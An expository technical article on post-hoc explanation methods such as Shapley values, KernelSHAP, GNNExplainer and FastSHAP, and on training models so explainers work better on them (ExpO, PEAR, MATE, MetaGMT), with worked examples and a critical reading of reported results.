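# Meta-learned post-hoc explainers and the faithfulness of fast explanations

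## What a post-hoc explanation computes and why it is slow

Post-hoc explanation means explaining a machine-learning model's individual predictions after the model has been trained. A model that scores loan applications or classifies molecules as mutagenic or harmless outputs only a number or a label, without a reason. A post-hoc explainer takes such a model, called the *explained model*, and one input, and returns an account of what in the input led to the output. Many explainers run the explained model on altered copies of the input and record how the output changes, which can take hundreds or thousands of runs for a single explanation.

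Researchers have tried to move this work into training, so that it is done only once. One family of methods trains a second network that outputs the explanation in a single pass. Another trains the explained model itself differently, sometimes by meta-learning, so that ordinary explainers do better on it afterwards. With both, the fast explanation may no longer describe what the model does. To judge whether it does, we need to know what the slow explainers compute.

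### Features, present and absent

A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a score for its influence on the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put many attribution methods into one form, a sum:

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is the feature's score, and φ₀ is the output when no features are present. LIME, a popular explainer that fits a small linear model around one input, has this form, as did five other methods in use at the time.

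A loan model that expects twelve numbers cannot run on seven, so "absent" needs a definition. The *value function*, v(S), is the rule that sets the explained model's output when only the features in the set S are present. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three common rules. The single-reference rule replaces every absent feature with a fixed value, such as zero or the average. The marginal rule draws values for the absent features from the data, ignoring the present ones, and averages the model's outputs over many draws. The conditional rule also averages, but only over values that occur together with the present features. This keeps the altered inputs realistic but is much harder to estimate.

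### The Shapley value

Given a value function, the most widely used way to divide credit among features is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 in cooperative game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is how much adding it changes the output, averaged over all orders in which features can be added.

Take a model with two features and suppose that v is 0 with neither feature present, 4 with feature 1 alone, 2 with feature 2 alone and 10 with both. There are two possible orders:

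| Order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| 2, then 1 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

The scores 6 and 4 add up to the 10 points being explained. Alone, the features contribute 4 and 2 points. The other 4 points arise only when the features are combined, and the Shapley value splits them evenly between the two.

For d features the formula is

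φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that lacks feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i; with two features it is always 1/2.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores sum to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This is a strong argument for Shapley values, but it takes the value function as given and doesn't help anyone choose one. Consider a model that returns ten times its first feature and ignores its second, on data where the second feature always copies the first and each is 0 or 1 half the time. For an input where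 both are 1, the marginal rule gives scores of 5 and 0. The conditional rule gives 2.5 and 2.5, because knowing either feature is enough to know the other. Both pairs are exact Shapley values for the same prediction. The first is the right choice for finding which inputs enter the model's arithmetic, while the second is defensible for finding what information the prediction rests on. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and they ask researchers to report theirs.

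### From subsets to a regression

The formula needs v for every subset of features, and d features have 2ᵈ subsets. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) tested explainers on census data with 12 features, which have 4,096 subsets, and on company-bankruptcy data with 96 features, which have about 8 × 10²⁸. Under the marginal rule, each value of v is an average over many runs of the model.

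KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets around the enumeration by treating the problem as curve fitting. It looks for the additive model g that best matches v across subsets, minimizing

Σ w(S) · (v(S) − g(S))²

with the weights

w(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) counts the subsets of the same size as S. With exactly these weights, the best-fitting coefficients are the Shapley values. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) places the result in an older line of work on summarizing games by simple ones, in which other weights lead to other recognizable solutions.

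With four features, a subset of one or three has weight 1/4 and a subset of two has weight 1/8, so nearly empty and nearly full subsets count for more. For the empty and full sets, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the fit must be exact there. Software can enforce this with a constraint or, as *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes, replace the infinite weight with a large constant such as a million.

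We can check this with the two-feature example. Both single-feature subsets get weight 1/2, and the constraint is φ₁ + φ₂ = 10. Minimizing ½(4 − φ₁)² + ½(2 − φ₂)² under that constraint again gives φ₁ = 6 and φ₂ = 4, each 2 more than the value for that feature alone.

The regression still has one row per subset, so it saves computation only when solved on a sample of subsets. The software package *shapr* (2025), for instance, draws subsets with probability proportional to their weights and always includes the empty and full subsets. Each evaluation of v helps estimate every feature's score, whereas older sampling methods estimated each feature's score separately. Sampling introduces error, which shrinks only as the number of runs grows. On three tabular datasets, Jethani and colleagues found that KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per explanation to match the accuracy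 of their own trained explainer. They measured accuracy as distance from a *reference explanation*, which a slow method has computed close to convergence. The whole fit must be repeated for each new input.

### A mask over a graph

Some explainers search directly for a small part of the input that is enough to produce the prediction, rather than scoring features by averaging over subsets. The standard example works on graphs. A graph neural network makes predictions about graphs, such as predictions about the people in a social network or about a molecule whose atoms are nodes and whose bonds are edges. In each layer, every node receives messages from its neighbours and updates its vector of numbers, so after three layers a node's prediction depends on everything within three edges of it.

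Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, ask which of those edges matter for one node's prediction. Testing every subgraph is hopeless, since even 20 edges allow about a million. GNNExplainer makes the choice continuous instead. It gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, multiplies the graph's edges by these weights, runs the network on the weakened graph, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimize

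−log P(y | masked graph) + size penalty + entropy penalty

where y is the class that the network predicted on the full graph. The first term is small when the masked graph still yields the prediction. The size penalty is proportional to the sum of the edge weights and pushes them down. The entropy penalty is largest for a weight of 0.5 and pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. A threshold then removes the weak edges, and what is left is the explanation. A similar mask can pick out the node features that matter.

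An example with invented probabilities and the size coefficient that Ying and colleagues used, 0.005, shows how the terms trade off. Suppose that 40 edges feed into a node and that the network gives the predicted class a probability of 0.95 when all of them are kept. The loss is then 0.05 for the prediction plus 0.20 for size, or 0.25. If six of the edges alone give a probability of 0.90, keeping only those reduces the loss to 0.11 plus 0.03, or 0.14, so minimizing the loss favors the six edges over the full set.

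For every explanation, Ying and colleagues ran 100 to 300 rounds of this optimization, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network. The method therefore needs the explained model's gradients, whereas KernelSHAP needs only its outputs. It also is not guaranteed to find the best mask, because its derivation assumes a convexity that neural networks lack. The evidence for it is experimental. On synthetic graphs with planted patterns, such as five nodes in the shape of a house, GNNExplainer recovered the pattern's edges 17.1% more accurately on average than the alternatives. These experiments tested whether it recovers the pattern that determines the labels. The networks probably relied on that pattern, since they classified at least 95% of nodes correctly, but they could have used some other cue.

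### Paying once

KernelSHAP and GNNExplainer both hold the explained model fixed and search, for a single input, for the explanation that minimizes an *explanation loss*. This loss is the weighted squared error in KernelSHAP and the lost probability plus the penalties in GNNExplainer. It differs from the *task loss*, which is the quantity the explained model minimized in its own training, such as cross-entropy on labels. Explainers that start over for every input are *per-instance explainers*, and their total computation grows in proportion to the number of inputs. *Efficient XAI Techniques*, a survey by Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023), reports that a Shapley-based method takes about 27 seconds to explain one 32-by-32-pixel image.

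*Amortization* means doing a fixed amount of computation once, in training, so that each later explanation takes little. An *explainer network* takes an input and outputs its explanation in one forward pass. FastSHAP, the method of Jethani and colleagues, trains such a network with KernelSHAP's loss. If training took as much computation as ten million runs of the explained model, and a per-instance explainer needed 2,000 runs for each explanation, the network would use less computation overall after 5,000 explanations, ignoring the small amount needed to run the network itself.

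A per-instance explainer devotes all its computation to the input at hand, and more computation produces a better explanation. An explainer network instead applies what it learned from many other inputs. Chuang and colleagues warn that this may make it less accurate. One would expect the loss to be greatest for unusual inputs, which are often the ones people want explained.

### Learning a starting point

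The other approach leaves the explainer unchanged and changes how the explained model is trained. Some researchers do this using ideas from *meta-learning*, in which an outer training loop adjusts parameters according to the result of an inner loop of learning. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the best-known method, MAML, to train models that can learn a new task from a few examples. MAML treats whole tasks the way ordinary training treats single examples.

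The inner loop takes the current parameters θ and adapts them to one task by one or a few gradient steps of size α:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

The outer loop measures the loss of the *adapted* parameters, on fresh data from the same task, and uses it to move the *original* ones, with its own step size β and a sum over several tasks:

θ ← θ − β∇ Σ L(θ′)

MAML takes the outer gradient with respect to θ, although the loss depends on θ′. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, the task's loss is (θ − 5)², the starting point is 3 and α = 0.25. The gradient is −4, so the inner step moves the parameter to 4 and the loss falls from 4 to 1. MAML then computes how that final loss would change if the starting point were slightly different. Moving the starting point by some amount moves the adapted parameter by half as much, so the outer gradient is 2 · (4 − 5) · ½ = −1. With β = 0.1, the starting point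 becomes 3.1, and MAML discards the adapted value of 4. The factor of ½ comes from differentiating through the inner step, which itself contains a gradient. In a large network, this requires an additional backward pass.

In meta-learning for explanations, the inner task can be to explain a prediction. Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini (2021) take this approach in *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks*. Their method, MATE, uses GNNExplainer's loss in the inner loop and the task loss in the outer loop.

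### Three ways for an explanation to be good

Both routes aim to lower an explanation loss or to reach a low one sooner, which is useful only if a low loss corresponds to a good explanation. An explanation can be good in at least three senses. *Faithfulness* is how closely it matches what determines the explained model's output. *Plausibility* is how closely it matches what a person would expect or accept as a reason. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for keeping these two strictly apart, because a convincing explanation that misdescribes the model may be the worst outcome. *Simulability* is how much an explanation helps a student, human or machine, predict the explained model's outputs on new inputs.

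An explanation can seem reasonable and help people predict a model's decisions without being faithful to the model. In an invented example, a loan model approves an application if and only if the applicant's postcode is on a certain list. Most people in the listed postcodes earn well, so income and postcode point to the same decision for nine applicants in ten. One explainer gives the whole score to income. A loan officer would find that reasonable, and a student who learned from it to predict approval for high earners would be right nine times in ten, but the explanation is false because the model never uses income. A second explainer gives the whole score to postcode. This explanation is faithful, but it looks odd or even objectionable, and it does little to help a student who has seen only a dozen of the thousands of postcodes predict the decision for an applicant from a new one.

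Changing the input exposes the first explanation, because the decision stays the same when the applicant's income rises and the postcode is kept. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the rival criteria for faithfulness all test an explanation's claim about the model against comparison points, but they differ over which points to use and how. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available proxies rest on different assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg had already given up on a yes-or-no verdict. They argue that any explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong somewhere, so it is more useful to ask how faithful it is and on which inputs.

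Experiments with people confirm that an explanation can have one of the three properties without the others. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had 32 trained undergraduates predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations of other examples. Of five methods, only LIME clearly improved their predictions across the two kinds of test on tabular data, by about 11 percentage points, and none clearly did on film reviews. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped, which is direct evidence against using approval as a stand-in for understanding. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit the inputs and see the predictions and explanations change, but afterwards they still predicted the model little better than chance, even for linear models, whose scores are about as faithful as scores can be.

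Replacing the human student with a language model makes the test cheap but introduces another weakness. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) hid the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" so that the student could not simply solve the task by itself. They then tried an "explanation" that consisted only of the predicted class's name. It beat every real method because it told the student which label stood for which class, even though it contained no information about how the explained model decides.

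### Which model can still change

The options for getting fast explanations depend on whether the explained model is still in training. If it is, its training can be changed, as in MATE. Spinelli and colleagues point out that most explanation methods are applied only after training, when it is too late to choose, among several equally accurate models, one that is easier to explain. If the model is finished, because a vendor supplied it or a regulator has approved it as it stands, only an explainer can be trained, since retraining would produce a different model and the explanations would describe that one.

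## Training a model so that explainers work better on it

If a model is still in training, the most direct way to make it easier to explain is to add a second loss term that moves its parameters towards predictions an explainer can describe well. A coefficient sets this term's weight relative to the task loss.

### Penalizing the error of a linear explanation

If a model bends sharply around an input, no linear function fits it there, and the linear explanation that LIME gives will be wrong however carefully LIME computes it. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, therefore trained models to bend less. Their method, ExpO, minimizes

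(1/N) Σ [ L(xᵢ) + γ · R(xᵢ) ]

over the N training inputs, where L is the task loss, R is the error of a linear explanation around the input, and γ is the weight of that error. Running LIME itself at every training step could be too slow, and gradients might not pass through it, so ExpO uses a stand-in. It draws m random points x′ near the input, runs the model f on them, and fits the linear function g that best matches the outputs. The penalty is the part that the fit fails to capture:

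R(x) = (1/m) Σ ( f(x′) − g(x′) )²

Suppose the model is f(x) = x² and the three sampled points are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The outputs are 0.25, 1 and 2.25. The best-fitting line is 2x − 0.83, which misses the outputs by 0.08, 0.17 and 0.08, so the penalty R is about 0.014. For the model f(x) = 10x the penalty is zero, although its output changes five times as fast around x = 1. ExpO therefore penalizes curvature but not steepness. When Plumb and colleagues instead penalized the size of the network's weights, a generic way to keep a network simple, the explanations hardly improved.

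Plumb and colleagues trained networks on seven regression datasets, 20 times each, and measured how well the explanations matched the model on unseen inputs. LIME's mean squared error around an input fell from 0.140 to 0.057 on house prices and from 0.033 to 0.0025 on wine ratings. Explanations from MAPLE, a similar explainer that learns from the data which points count as near, also improved. Plumb and colleagues say the smallest improvements were around 25%, but a few in their results are closer to 20%. For example, LIME's error at the input itself fell from 0.100 to 0.080 on a dataset about communities.

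The penalty did not reduce accuracy. Prediction error fell from 0.583 to 0.557 on the largest dataset, where the model predicts the year of a song, and changes on the other datasets were mostly within the noise. On a hospital dataset, where the model predicts whether a patient will die, accuracy was 83.0% without the penalty and 83.4% with it. A version of ExpO that requires less computation, because it varies one randomly chosen feature at a time, scored 82.0%. These figures reflect favorable values of γ, which Plumb and colleagues chose for each dataset by the loss on validation data. When they deliberately set γ too high on a breast-cancer dataset, the explanations became far more exact but the model became less accurate.

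They also tested whether people could use the explanations. Participants had to raise a model's predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time, guided by an explanation that was updated after each change. The 54 participants included in the analysis needed 8.0 changes on average with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the ordinary one. Of these, 28 found the ExpO model's explanations more useful, 11 chose the ordinary model's, and 15 had no preference. Some of the 11 liked the ordinary model because it reached the target quickly, probably through unexpected jumps in its predicted price. A simple program that relied only on the explanations also did better with the ExpO model, so the advantage did not depend on what people learned during the task.

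The penalty changes the model itself as well as making it easier to describe. In the housing examples, the ExpO model generally relied more on the share of poorer residents and less on distance to jobs, access to highways and property tax.

### Penalizing disagreement between explainers

A developer who runs two explainers on one prediction often gets different feature rankings and has no good way to choose between them. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) tried to remove this disagreement through training. Their method, PEAR, computes two attributions during training. Grad is the gradient of the output with respect to each feature at the input, and IntGrad is built on the average of that gradient along a straight path leading to the input. If the model were linear along the path, the gradient would be constant, so the average would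 equal the gradient at the input.

The loss is

(1 − λ) · task loss − λ · [ μ · s + (1 − μ) · p ]

where p is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of scores, s is the (Spearman) correlation between their ranks, and λ and μ are weights between 0 and 1. The published formula has a plus sign before the second term, which would reward disagreement, but the accompanying text makes clear that the term should push the explainers together.

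PEAR needs both Pearson and Spearman correlations because each can miss differences that the other detects. The scores (10, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and (10, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) have a Pearson correlation above 0.99, since the first feature dominates, but they rank the other three features in opposite orders and have a Spearman correlation of only 0.2. Ranks change in jumps and have no useful gradient, so PEAR replaces them with a smooth approximation.

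Schwarzschild and colleagues trained small networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. Their clearest measure is the share of feature pairs that two explainers rank in the same order. On California house prices, training with λ = 0.5 raised this share from 87% to 96% for Grad and IntGrad, and from 56% to 79% for LIME and SmoothGrad, neither of which appears in the loss.

The cost in accuracy depends on the dataset:

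| Test accuracy (%) | Logistic regression | Ordinary network | PEAR, λ = 0.5 | PEAR, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

The PEAR columns use μ = 0.75, the setting in most of the experiments. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the drop in accuracy acceptable as long as the network still beats logistic regression, which needs no post-hoc explainer because its coefficients are the explanation. On California housing, the network loses half of its lead over logistic regression at λ = 0.5, which is a large drop by that standard. With μ = 0 and the same λ, it scored 80.3%, below logistic regression, so anyone using PEAR on that dataset would need to choose μ carefully.

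Two explainers can also agree on explanations that are useless. To test for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often an explainer placed at least one of them in its top five. With PEAR, the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on the electricity data and from 43.1% to 0.1% for SmoothGrad on the bank data. They conclude that PEAR does not corrupt the explanations. The California results are less reassuring, since the rate rose for five of the six explainers, including SHAP, from 8.7% to 20.4%. Even so, random scores would have put at least one of the added features in the top five more than 98% of the time.

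PEAR's networks become more nearly linear as λ rises, as expected from the choice of Grad and IntGrad, but this does not fully account for the agreement between the explainers. When Schwarzschild and colleagues made networks more linear with weight decay, a standard method that shrinks the weights, agreement barely increased.

### MATE's three updates

A developer could do the same for a graph network by fitting a GNNExplainer mask during training and adding its explanation loss to the task loss. MATE, by Spinelli and colleagues, is less direct. It uses two loops borrowed from MAML to steer training toward "interpretable minima", their name for the equally accurate parameter settings that are easier to explain.

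Each round of MATE begins by picking one node at random and extracting the part of the graph that can influence its prediction. If the model classifies whole graphs, MATE picks a graph instead. It then creates a fresh mask W and fits it exactly as GNNExplainer would, with the model's parameters θ held fixed:

W ← W − δ ∇_W Lₑ(θ, W)  (K times)

Here Lₑ is GNNExplainer's explanation loss. After K steps the mask is a rough explanation of what the model currently does at that node.

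Next, MATE holds the mask fixed and changes the model to suit it. Starting from a copy θ′ = θ, it takes T steps of

θ′ ← θ′ − α ∇_θ′ Lₑ(θ′, W)

Explanations normally have to fit the model, but here the model is trained to fit the explanations. The adapted model assigns the predicted class a higher probability when given only the masked graph. GNNExplainer's penalties on the size and entropy of the mask don't affect this training, because they depend only on the mask parameters W and so have no gradient with respect to the model's parameters.

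Finally, MATE runs the adapted model on the entire graph, computes the ordinary task loss L against the labels, and uses the result to update the original parameters:

θ ← θ − β ∇_θ L(θ′)

As in MAML, this gradient passes back through the adaptation steps, and θ′ is then discarded. Spinelli and colleagues set K = 30, δ = 0.03 and α = 0.0001 throughout, and set β to 0.003 for node classification and 0.001 for graph classification. They chose T from 1, 3, 5 and 10 for each dataset.

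### What the outer loss rewards

MAML measures the same kind of loss in both loops, whereas MATE adapts the parameters to an explanation and then measures how well they do at classification. This changes what training favors, as a first-order expansion shows. With T = 1,

L(θ′) = L(θ − α∇Lₑ) ≈ L(θ) − α ∇L · ∇Lₑ

and with more steps the second term is roughly T times as large. The first term is the ordinary task loss. The second is a dot product between two gradients, which is positive when a step that lowers the explanation loss also lowers the task loss. Minimizing the whole expression thus favors parameters where the two gradients agree.

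The explanation loss itself does not appear in the expression. A model can therefore score well despite a very high explanation loss, provided that reducing that loss would also help with classification, and being at the exact minimum of the explanation loss does not improve its score, because the gradient there is zero. Spinelli and colleagues describe their goal as a model that "can quickly converge to a good explanation", but their outer loop evaluates L after the adaptation, and it would have to evaluate Lₑ to measure progress towards that goal.

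The difference is easy to see with a single parameter. Let the task loss be (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1, and the explanation loss (θ − 3)²/2, which is lowest at 3. Ordinary training ends at θ = 1. With α = 0.1, one adaptation step gives

θ′ = θ − 0.1(θ − 3) = 0.9θ + 0.3

so the outer loss is (0.9θ − 0.7)²/2. It is lowest at θ = 7/9, or about 0.78. From there the adaptation step carries the parameter to exactly 1, where the task loss is zero. The outer loop has learned to compensate in advance for the pull of the explanation loss, and it does so by moving the parameter *away* from 3.

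A penalty of the kind used in ExpO has the opposite effect. Adding one tenth of the explanation loss to the task loss puts the minimum at 1.3/1.1, or about 1.18:

| Training | Final θ | Task loss | Explanation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Penalty with γ = 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.02 | 1.65 |
| MATE with α = 0.1, T = 1 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 2.47 |

The dot product of the two gradients explains the direction. Between 1 and 3 the gradients have opposite signs, because reducing one loss increases the other. Below 1 both losses fall as θ grows, so the gradients have the same sign. More adaptation steps strengthen the effect. With T = 3, θ has to start at about 0.26 to end at 1.

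This toy case leaves out most of what could make MATE work in a real network. With one parameter there is a single best value for the task, whereas a network has many minima that are about equally good, and MATE's purpose is to choose among them. The dot product can't do that, because at an exact minimum of the task loss the gradient ∇L is zero. The next term in the expansion can. At such a minimum, with T = 1, it is

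½ α² · ∇Lₑᵀ H ∇Lₑ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss, which describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The term is small at minima where adapting to an explanation barely disturbs the classification. A minimum can have this property simply because the explanation gradient is small there, and with a cross-entropy loss the gradient is small when the masked graph already yields the predicted class with near certainty. So MATE could favor low explanation losses indirectly. It would be a weak preference, since it shrinks with the square of α, and training can cancel part of it by shifting the parameters as in the toy case.

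In the toy case, the two losses also conflict from the start, whereas in MATE they are probably much closer. MATE's explanation loss is the cross-entropy for the predicted class on a graph with weakened edges. When the prediction is correct, this is the task loss on that graph. Adapting to the explanation then resembles a little extra training on graphs with weakened edges, which might well make a network rely on fewer edges. Real training also differs from the toy case because MATE fits a new mask to a new node in every round. In addition, Spinelli and colleagues update with Adam, an optimizer that rescales gradients, so even the step size does not follow the formulas exactly.

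Spinelli and colleagues plotted GNNExplainer's loss for every node they explained on two of their datasets. The loss started lower on MATE-trained models than on models with standard training, and it often ended lower too. But on Tree-grids, one of the two datasets, the explanations of MATE-trained models matched the planted pattern less well.

### Six datasets and three explainers

Spinelli and colleagues tested MATE on five synthetic datasets and one real one. In the synthetic datasets, a planted pattern determines the labels and every node has identical features, so the network can learn only from the shape of the graph. BA-shapes is a random graph with five-node houses attached, and BA-community joins two such graphs. Tree-cycles is a tree with six-node rings attached, and Tree-grids is a tree with nine-node grids attached. BA-2motifs has 800 small graphs, each containing either a house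 or a ring. The real dataset, MUTAG, contains molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, and the pattern to find is a chemical group, NH₂ or NO₂.

For each dataset, they trained one kind of network with and without MATE and ran three explainers on both versions: GNNExplainer; PGExplainer, which trains a network to produce the masks; and SubgraphX, which searches through subgraphs and returns one. They scored the explanations by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge inside the planted pattern gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect explainer scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

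| AUC, ordinary → MATE | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | SubgraphX |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-shapes | 0.763 → 0.851 | 0.997 → 1.000 | 0.548 → 0.564 |
| BA-community | 0.640 → 0.688 | 0.868 → 0.910 | 0.473 → 0.525 |
| Tree-cycles | 0.479 → 0.523 | 0.793 → 0.870 | 0.617 → 0.642 |
| Tree-grids | 0.668 → 0.628 | 0.423 → 0.853 | 0.516 → 0.613 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.491 → 0.500 | 0.101 → 0.963 | 0.610 → 0.555 |
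| MUTAG | 0.637 → 0.680 | 0.811 → 0.873 | 0.529 → 0.576 |

The score rose in 16 of the 18 pairs. PGExplainer and SubgraphX also improved, even though MATE used only GNNExplainer in training.

The gains are less impressive in size than in number. Spinelli and colleagues report average increases of 4.6 points for GNNExplainer and 4.7 for SubgraphX, where a point is 0.01 of AUC. Those averages can be reproduced only by leaving out, for each explainer, the dataset on which it got worse. Over all six datasets, the averages are 3.2 and 3.0. Several of the improved scores are still close to 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing. GNNExplainer reaches 0.523 on Tree-cycles and 0.500 on BA-2motifs, so a user would learn almost nothing about the planted pattern from its explanations, with or without MATE.

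The reported average of 24.6 points for PGExplainer includes all six datasets, but Tree-grids and BA-2motifs account for nearly nine tenths of it, and the average over the other four is 4.6. On both Tree-grids and BA-2motifs, PGExplainer had failed on the ordinary model. A score of 0.101 means that it ranked the pattern's edges below the others almost every time, and reversing its scores would have given 0.899. Spinelli and colleagues themselves point to a problem with the Tree-grids baseline. They built their code on an earlier attempt to replicate PGExplainer and used the settings tuned there, but that attempt had not reproduced the original result on Tree-grids. With MATE, PGExplainer got back to about the level that its inventors had reported for an ordinary model. MATE may make PGExplainer less likely to fail, which would be valuable, but that is different from improving explanations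 that already work.

Classification accuracy hardly changed. The figures are for training, validation and test data:

| Accuracy | Ordinary | MATE |
|---|---|---|
| BA-shapes | 0.96 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| BA-community | 0.85 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.84 / 0.70 / 0.74 |
| Tree-cycles | 0.95 / 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.98 / 0.97 |
| Tree-grids | 0.97 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.98 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.99 / 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 |
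| MUTAG | 0.83 / 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.82 / 0.82 / 0.78 |

The largest drop in accuracy is four points, on the validation data of BA-community, where test accuracy rose by one point. On most of these datasets, classification is nearly perfect with or without MATE, so they are a weak test of whether MATE reduces accuracy.

Spinelli and colleagues compared MATE only with ordinary training. They did not include a third model trained with GNNExplainer's loss as a plain penalty, so we cannot tell from their results whether the two loops contribute anything that a simpler method would not. Under the thinned-graph reading of the inner step, an even simpler alternative would be to delete some edges at random during training.

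### Varying the number of steps

On Tree-cycles, Spinelli and colleagues varied the two step counts. With K fixed at 30, they changed the number of adaptation steps:

| T | Test accuracy | PGExplainer AUC | GNNExplainer AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.893 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.870 | 0.523 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.832 | 0.554 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.850 | 0.545 |

Test accuracy was five points lower with ten steps than with three, and training accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.90. The toy case shows the same pattern, since the parameters have to start further from the task's optimum when the adaptation moves them further. GNNExplainer does better at five or ten steps, while PGExplainer does best at one, so the best value of T depends on which explainer will be used.

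They then fixed T at 3 and varied K, the number of steps spent on fitting the mask:

| K | Test accuracy | PGExplainer AUC | GNNExplainer AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.847 | 0.473 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.850 | 0.494 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.900 | 0.542 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 0.918 | 0.547 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.902 | 0.534 |
| 60 | 0.94 | 0.838 | 0.500 |
| 70 | 0.97 | 0.821 | 0.546 |
| 80 | 0.97 | 0.901 | 0.546 |
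| 90 | 0.97 | 0.838 | 0.503 |

Spinelli and colleagues see a "sweet spot" between 20 and 50 steps, but their results support this only loosely, since 80 steps did about as well as 40 and clearly better than 20. Much of the pattern is probably noise, because there is no obvious reason why a mask fitted for 80 steps should help when masks fitted for 60 or 90 do not.

The setting K = 30, T = 3 appears in both tables, but PGExplainer scores 0.870 in one and 0.900 in the other, and GNNExplainer scores 0.523 and 0.542. These differences of two or three points hint at how much noise there is, and they are about as large as the average gain for GNNExplainer or SubgraphX. For the main results, Spinelli and colleagues repeated each explanation with ten random seeds. The resulting error margins, often less than 0.01, show how much the *explainer* varies on a given model, but not how much the scores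 would change if one trained the model again.

The gain still looks solid for PGExplainer on Tree-cycles. Its 13 scores with MATE in the two ablation tables range from 0.821 to 0.918, all above the 0.793 it reached on the ordinary model. GNNExplainer scored 0.479 on the ordinary model, and 12 of its 13 scores with MATE are higher. It is uncertain whether the ordinary model was typical.

### A successor with explanations built in

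Later work applies the idea to graph networks that produce an explanation along with each prediction. *Towards Few-Shot Self-Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Peng, 2024) meta-trains such a network to handle new tasks from a few examples. Bhattacharya, Shankar and colleagues (2025) build directly on MATE in *MetaGMT*. They object that MATE depends on a post-hoc explainer, which works separately from the model's own reasoning and may produce different output with different random seeds.

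MetaGMT builds on GMT, a network in two parts. An extractor gives every edge a score between 0 and 1, and a classifier makes its prediction from the graph with its edges weighted by those scores. The scores also serve as the explanation. GMT's loss combines the task loss with a term that keeps the scores near a chosen level of sparsity. MetaGMT puts these two terms in separate loops. It samples a node and the edges around it, adapts a copy of the classifier for three steps on the sparsity term, and then uses the copy's task loss on the full graph to update both the extractor and the classifier. The outer loss is again the task loss after adaptation to a different objective, so the first-order expansion applies here too.

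Bhattacharya and colleagues repeated their experiments with ten seeds (0 to 9), which gives a better idea of the variation between runs. Their hardest test is SP-Motif, a synthetic dataset in which a planted pattern determines each graph's label, while the rest of the graph is misleadingly correlated with the label in training. A parameter b sets the strength of this correlation.

| AUC, mean ± standard deviation | GMT | MetaGMT |
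|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 0.980 ± 0.015 | 0.984 ± 0.011 |
| MUTAG | 0.931 ± 0.021 | 0.926 ± 0.021 |
| SP-Motif, b = 0.5 | 0.726 ± 0.080 | 0.800 ± 0.028 |
| SP-Motif, b = 0.7 | 0.721 ± 0.149 | 0.802 ± 0.083 |
| SP-Motif, b = 0.9 | 0.668 ± 0.124 | 0.696 ± 0.042 |

At b = 0.5, the gain of 7 points is nearly three times its standard error. At b = 0.9, where the false clue is strongest, the gain is smaller than its standard error and could easily be chance. MetaGMT's scores also vary much less between seeds on all three versions of SP-Motif, which matters to anyone who trains the model only once. A second version of GMT, which averages predictions over randomly sampled subgraphs, gained 5 points at b = 0.5 and lost about 1 on MUTAG. Training with the two loops takes notably more compute.

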